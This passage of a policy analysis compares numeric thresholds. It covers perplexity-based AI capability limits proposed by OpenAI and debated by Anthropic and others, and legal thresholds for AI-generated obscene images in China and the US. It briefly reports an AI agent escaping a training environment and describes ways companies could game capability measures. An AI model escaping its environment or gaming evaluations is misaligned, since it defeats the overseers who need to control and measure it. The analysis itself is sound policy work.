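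A fixed list of tests also goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a model passes nearly every task on a list, the list no longer shows how far the model is past the threshold, much as a count of images stopped separating minor offenders from serious ones.

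### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well they predict unseen text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most of what AI companies do as ways of using an ability that comes from this prediction. OpenAI published its own scores, although they show competitors how its models compare.

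As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5 to the correct tokens in a four-token text, its loss is about 1.21 and its perplexity about 3.4. This means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Better models score lower on both measures, so a capability limit based on either would be a floor that developers promise not to go below.

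OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits would cap how capable such systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They say OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment. The post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty.

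Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of training, so it still falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the proposal and quotes a comment making this point from a METR employee speaking personally.

OpenAI's figures also show perplexity's main weakness. It reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would have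 permitted almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2, so a perplexity limit would constrain companies more now than it would have then.

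Comparing companies is difficult too, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,950 on the same article. If the first splits the article into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 1.5 and its perplexity about 4.5. If the second splits it into 1,200 longer tokens, the figures are 1.625 and 5.1. The second model's perplexity is 13 per cent higher, although both models predicted the article equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which texts to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could assemble a shared set of texts fairly easily.

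### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and wrote that a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

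Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, point out that companies could also game the score. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some tokens that do occur, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changes its training objective for good technical reasons and gets a worse score as a side effect. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

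A limit on one stage of training would also push effort into the others. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that companies would try to get more from reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. A company could catch up very quickly if the limit later loosened or if it broke the limit. Larsen and colleagues also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

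Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect that outsiders would spot blatant gaming and that the companies could add limits on other kinds of progress later. Pachocki had already listed several of these problems and proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both accept that companies may need to slow down together and that one number is not enough.

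### Whose judgement?

Companies generally defend capability thresholds by arguing that informed judgement is better than a crude number. A compute figure ranks an inefficient model as more dangerous than an efficient one, and a perplexity figure can rank GPT-5.2 no higher than GPT-4. People who have used a model for months, read its transcripts and run hundreds of tests can weigh evidence that no formula includes. METR's October work partly supports this, since its researchers and Anthropic's both found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

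But someone has to make the judgement, and at present that is usually the company that profits from the release. Larsen and colleagues consider even a flawed perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because a limit at least refers to something another person can measure. A company that misses a number has to explain itself, but one that relies on its own judgement can always find some evidence that its model is safe.

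Anthropic proposes a partial answer in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. That would answer much of the objection that the company marks its own work. For METR's assessment, though, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. If it keeps that right with the new evaluators, the public will learn their conclusions but may have to take most of the evidence on trust.

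## How do the ways of avoiding each threshold compare, and what repairs answer them?

An AI company that tests its own models also produces the result that determines whether its commitments apply. Other thresholds lack this weakness. Someone who posts a lie doesn't run the view counter, and a fraudster doesn't keep the bank records that show what he took. Much of the difference between thresholds depends on who produces the number and how hard it is to change.

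### Seven kinds of number

| Counted unit | Stands for | Who produces the number | What it costs to change | Known before or after the harm | How people get round it | How the law replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views and reposts | Reach | Readers, bots and the platform's counter | A few yuan for thousands of views | After | Many posts with few readers each | Adds up one author's posts over a year |
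| Files | Stock or effort | The offender, then police examiners | Almost nothing | Once the files exist, sometimes before anyone sees them | Dividing files among accounts or sellers | Adds them up if one person or team controlled them |
| Money | Gain or loss | Banks, payment firms and victims | Real money, apart from repair bills that victims choose | After | Small sums from many people, or free distribution | Counts intended loss and joins thefts in one scheme |
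| Victims | How widely the harm spread | Investigators, from complaints | Harming more people or fewer | After | Losses too small to report | Counts anyone whose details the offender used |
| Compute | Possible ability | The developer | About $14 million for 10²⁵ FLOP | Before | Efficient training, adapted models, more compute in use | Adds later training, and the EU can designate a model |
| Capability | What a model can do | Mostly the developer's own testers | Little, since testers can try less hard | After training, before release | Weak tests or loose definitions | Published frameworks and some outside evaluation |
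| Catastrophic harm | Disaster | Developers' forecasts, then courts | Depends on wording more than money | Forecast before, counted after | Many small incidents | Mostly none, because the laws count a single incident |

The view count is the cheapest number to change. Buying 5,000 visits would cost 5.50 yuan at the price in the 2019 Beijing case on fake traffic, while a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs roughly 18 million times as much.

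Content is so easy to produce and circulate that a person can cross a content threshold by accident, for example when a celebrity shares their joke or an image program runs overnight. The same person can stay below the threshold by dividing the material among posts, accounts or sellers. Developers are unlikely to cross a compute threshold by accident or to avoid one by dividing up the work. When they do escape one, it is mostly because a given ability takes less compute to train every year.

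Cheap generation puts nearly every content case over the old threshold, while more efficient training lets capable models stay under the compute threshold. A clause that counts split acts together helps mainly with content thresholds, and regular revision matters most for compute thresholds.

Because a mistake about images can add years in prison, while a mistake about compute mostly costs paperwork, the repairs below concentrate on content.

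### One operator and 300 people

Suppose one person in China uses an image generator to make 50,000 obscene images of 300 real adults from their public photographs. The person posts and sells the images through 20 accounts and earns 9,000 yuan.

Under the 2004 interpretation on obscene material, 50,000 images are ten times the top-tier threshold, so a court that counted images would have to sentence the operator to between ten years and life in prison. The income is 1,000 yuan below the lowest threshold, so a court that counted only money would find no crime. The number of people in the pictures affects neither result.

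The next table applies six repairs to this case. The first repair changes the counted unit and has two rows, one for income and one for people harmed. Each row uses an existing rule, sometimes from another country or another offence.

| Repair | Rule borrowed for the test | Is the operator caught? | How severely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chinese image count (2004) | Yes | 10 years to life |
| Count income | Chinese income line (2004) | No | No penalty |
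| Count people harmed | US fraud tiers before 2015 | Yes, if police identify enough victims | About twice the sentence for one victim |
| Drop the count | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Yes, from the first published image | Up to 2 years per violation |
| Make the count one factor | Chinese cloud-drive reply (2017) | Yes | Hard to predict, perhaps under 3 years |
| Use a gradual scale | Slope of the US fraud table | Yes | About 2 years 4 months on the scale below |
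| Join split acts | US rule on bulk email accounts | Yes | 10 years to life, instead of 3 to 10 years per account |
| Revise the numbers | Yearly US sentencing amendments | Depends on the new number | 3 to 10 years if every image line rises 25-fold |

### Counting money or people

Prosecutors in Wucheng measured by sales, which has the advantage that a program can make another thousand pictures but can't make anyone pay for them. Payment records are also easier to check than a hard drive. But under this measure, the operator in the example, who earned only 0.18 yuan an image, would escape conviction.

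Counting people measures the harm more closely, because each additional person is another victim. Software can raise this number too, since collecting photographs of 30,000 people is hardly more work than collecting 300. Before 2015, the US fraud guideline added six levels for 250 victims or more, which roughly doubles a sentence. But it counted mainly people who had lost money, and the 300 people here have lost none. Law360 reports that the Sentencing Commission considered a guideline for non-economic harm to victims of white-collar crime but left it out of the 2026 amendments.

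The drawback of this repair is that police must identify each person they count. If they can identify only 40 of the 300 faces, the count is 40.

Prosecutors can also account for the number of victims in the charges they bring. Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, describes a man who stocked drink machines in a Georgia school district. Officials said he had used AI to make abuse material of more than 150 victims. He was convicted on 118 counts of sexual exploitation of children and sentenced to 40 years.

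In the U.S. federal courts, sentencing guidelines limit how much each further charge adds. Under the rules in force until November 2026, six equally serious groups of charges, such as one group for each victim, brought the maximum increase of five levels. A seventh or three-hundredth victim added nothing more, although a judge could go above the recommended range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Multiple Counts Amendment* (2026) simplified these rules, but even a penalty based on the number of victims can stop rising if its table ends at a low number.

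### One image is enough

Lawmakers can drop the numeric threshold. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish even one "digital forgery" of an identifiable person. The term means an intimate image, made with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one.

For an adult victim, prosecutors must also prove several other things:

- the person did not consent to publication
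- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting
- the image is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause it, and psychological or reputational harm is enough

The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. In cases involving minors, prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish is also a crime. The court must order restitution and the forfeiture of any proceeds, so the offender would also lose the 9,000 yuan.

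Each published image can be an offence, so splitting images across accounts becomes pointless and nobody has to estimate a total from a sample. The Act also filled a gap in state law. According to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, every state had some protection against the sharing of real intimate images without consent, but many had none against images made with software.

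The Act still doesn't cover all of the operator's output, because an obviously artificial picture is not a digital forgery. The section doesn't define "publish", so a court would have to decide whether selling a pack to one customer counts as publishing.

The larger problem is that the law no longer grades the conduct. The maximum sentence for one image of one person is two years. If prosecutors brought one charge for each of the 300 victims, the theoretical maximum would be 600 years, so their choice of charges matters more than anything in the statute. Someone still has to decide how serious each case is. CyberScoop's *U.S. Sentencing Commission seeks input on criminal penalties for deepfakes* reported in 2025 that the Commission was asking whether to treat the new offence like harassment, blackmail or sending obscene material to minors.

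Other charges probably account for most of the first prison sentence imposed under the Act. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler of Ohio received 15 years in September 2026. He had made more than 700 images and posted them to a site devoted to child sexual abuse, and investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on his phone. He had also stalked and threatened several women. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, as well as to publishing digital forgeries.

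A rule without a numeric threshold needs another way to separate crime from private conduct. In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the test is whether someone published an image of a real person. US constitutional law draws a similar distinction. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel agreed with Steven Anderegg's trial judge that people may possess AI-made abuse images at home if the images show no real child.

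### Several factors, or a slope

Under the Chinese reply of 2017 on cloud drives, the operator is guilty at 200 images, and the other 49,800 matter only alongside factors such as income and the spread of the material, so the operator avoids an automatic ten years in prison. The Wucheng sellers sold fewer images for more money and received suspended terms, which suggests the operator might get less than three years.

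That could be too lenient, because the factors in the reply do not include harm to the people shown, although a judge could probably take it into account. More generally, sentences would be hard to predict. One court might stress the low income and suspend the sentence, while another might stress the 300 victims and impose eight years, and both could say they had followed the reply.

A gradual scale keeps the number but removes the tiers, which is close to what Kolber recommends. In the US fraud table, the sentence grows roughly as the 0.28th power of the loss. An illustrative scale for images with the same slope, starting at six months, would be

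months = 6 × (images / 200)^0.28

| Images | Sentence |
|---|---|
| 200 | 6 months |
| 2,500 | 12 months |
| 50,000 | 28 months |
| 500,000 | 54 months |

A gradual scale has no top tier, and ten times the output multiplies the sentence by only 1.9. But it still counts images, so it would give the same sentence for 50,000 images of one person as for 50,000 images of 300 people. It would also still jump from no sentence to six months at the two-hundredth image.

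A scale that flattens like this also makes splitting risky for the defendant. If a court sentenced the operator separately for 2,500 images on each of 20 accounts and added the terms, the total would be about 20 years instead of 28 months. The fraud guideline avoids this by adding up the losses first.

### Joining the pieces and revising the numbers

A clause like the one in the US bulk email law would stop the operator from using 20 accounts to split a top-tier case into 20 middle-tier ones. The outcome also depends on which images are counted together. Each account holds 2,500 images on average, but each victim appears in only about 167. The offence requires 200, so a court that counted victim by victim would find no offence by image count.

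Joining separate acts into one total is the natural reply to fragmentation, but it makes saturation worse because it pushes the total further past the highest threshold. It also requires proof that one person ran the accounts. Joining can turn many trivial acts into a serious one, so a clause that requires a common plan is safer for ordinary people than one that adds up everything they did in a year.

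Regular revision can fix thresholds that have gone out of date. The U.S. Sentencing Commission must review the US sentencing guidelines periodically and send any amendments to Congress by 1 May, as its *Submission of 2026 Amendments to Congress* (2026) explains. Yet the Commission went more than a decade without adjusting the loss table for inflation, as Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026) points out, even though it had the opportunity every year.

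A fixed timetable would be firmer. In China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the Beijing lawyer Xu Hao proposes that future AI laws include provisions that lawmakers can revise every two or three years. Some arithmetic supports an interval of that length. The top image tier in China starts at 25 times the basic line. If the typical offender's output began at the basic line and doubled every year, it would reach the top tier in

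log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 years

A review every two or three years would catch this in time. The 2004 counts for material showing adults have stood for 22 years.

Raising every image threshold enough to move the operator out of the top tier would also put some smaller sellers below the basic threshold. A tenfold increase would leave the operator exactly on the top threshold, at 50,000. A 25-fold increase would move the case to the middle tier, but the basic threshold would then be 5,000, and a person who sold 4,000 obscene images of one woman would commit no offence by image count. Lawmakers could avoid this by raising only the upper thresholds. Frequent changes would also make it harder for people to know the current numbers, and fair notice is one of the main reasons for having numeric thresholds.

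### The Supreme People's Court's document of September 2026

China's top court had a chance to address some of this in 2026. Xinhua's *China's supreme court highlights stronger crackdown on emerging crimes* (2026) reported in January that the court wanted stricter punishment for crimes committed with internet technologies, particularly AI. It said such crimes tend to be more covert, malicious and harmful.

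On 7 September the Supreme People's Court published its 24-article opinions on disputes involving AI. Under its general principles, courts should severely punish people who deliberately use AI to endanger national security, violate citizens' rights or disturb public order. Courts should also be cautious in handling innovative conduct in AI research and use, and follow the criminal law rules that they may punish only what the law defines as a crime and that the punishment must fit the offence.

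The document doesn't appear to change any threshold. The court's own summary describes its treatment of AI crimes as a statement of principle and mentions no numbers. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* mentions none either, and explains that the opinions are a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law, not a formal judicial interpretation. The 2004 and 2013 numbers come from judicial interpretations, so they remain in place. The instruction that punishment must fit the offence may give a judge some support for discounting an inflated count, but it doesn't say by how much.

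Guidance on counts could still come through individual cases. According to the court newspaper's account of the drafting, the drafters left open some questions they could not agree on, such as whether AI output can have copyright, and plan to address them first through reference cases and answers to judges' questions. The account's examples don't include counts, but the same method would suit them. A reference case that explained a discount would help lower courts more than another call for severity.

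In civil law, the opinions help the 300 people without setting any threshold. Using AI to make a recognisable likeness of someone without consent, and then using or publishing it, violates that person's rights even if there is only one image. Xinhua quotes Si Yanli, deputy head of the court's research office, as saying that a victim with evidence of a sexual rumour made with AI face-swapping can also ask for an injunction if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. The court can then order the user, the platform and the AI provider to act.

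The Chinese opinions also address the source of the images more directly than the US TAKE IT DOWN Act does. The Act requires a platform to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. But a generator can keep making versions that are not identical, and the average victim in the example would apparently have to report 167 of them. Under the Chinese opinions, a provider that has received notice can be liable if it fails to take measures such as no longer generating the content or blocking the prompts that produce it. One effective block could prevent many variants, although the victim first has to find out which service made the images.

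### More room for officials

The strongest objection to loosening numeric thresholds is that officials would gain discretion over speech. In China's defamation rule, the threshold both exposes people to charges and protects them. Someone whose post has had 4,000 views and 300 reposts can cite those figures in their defense, and the accuser then needs another ground. If the count became one factor among several, that person would have to persuade a judge that the post was not serious. If lawmakers dropped the count, a false remark to a few friends could lead to a prosecution.

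Police already have this freedom where no number applies. *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* (Jiang, 2026) describes a woman in Sichuan who published a false, chatbot-written story about a drunken man attacking bystanders. Police found it during routine online patrols and gave her an administrative penalty, a lesser sanction that requires no criminal trial. The offence of "creating disturbances" has no view-count threshold either. Loosening the defamation threshold would make defamation more like these offences.

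American critics made a related argument about the TAKE IT DOWN Act. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Senator Cory Booker held up the bill in 2024 over vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, and later negotiated modest changes. Cole notes concerns that people could misuse the 48-hour deadline to censor lawful material. The Act makes this more likely because a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete.

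The objection is weaker for intimate images than for defamation or rumours. Whether a picture shows a recognisable person, and whether that person agreed to its publication, are fairly narrow questions of fact, while deciding whether a rumour has "seriously" disturbed public order depends much more on what officials think of the rumour. Dropping the count therefore seems justified for realistic sexual images of real people, but copying the approach into defamation law would be a mistake.

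For speech offences, a safer change would keep the number as a minimum that prosecutors must prove, and let the other factors reduce a sentence but never replace the count. This would restrict prosecutors more than China's present defamation rule, which allows a case to proceed on "other serious circumstances" when the count is low. It would disadvantage people who face many small attacks and can't prove that one author was behind them.
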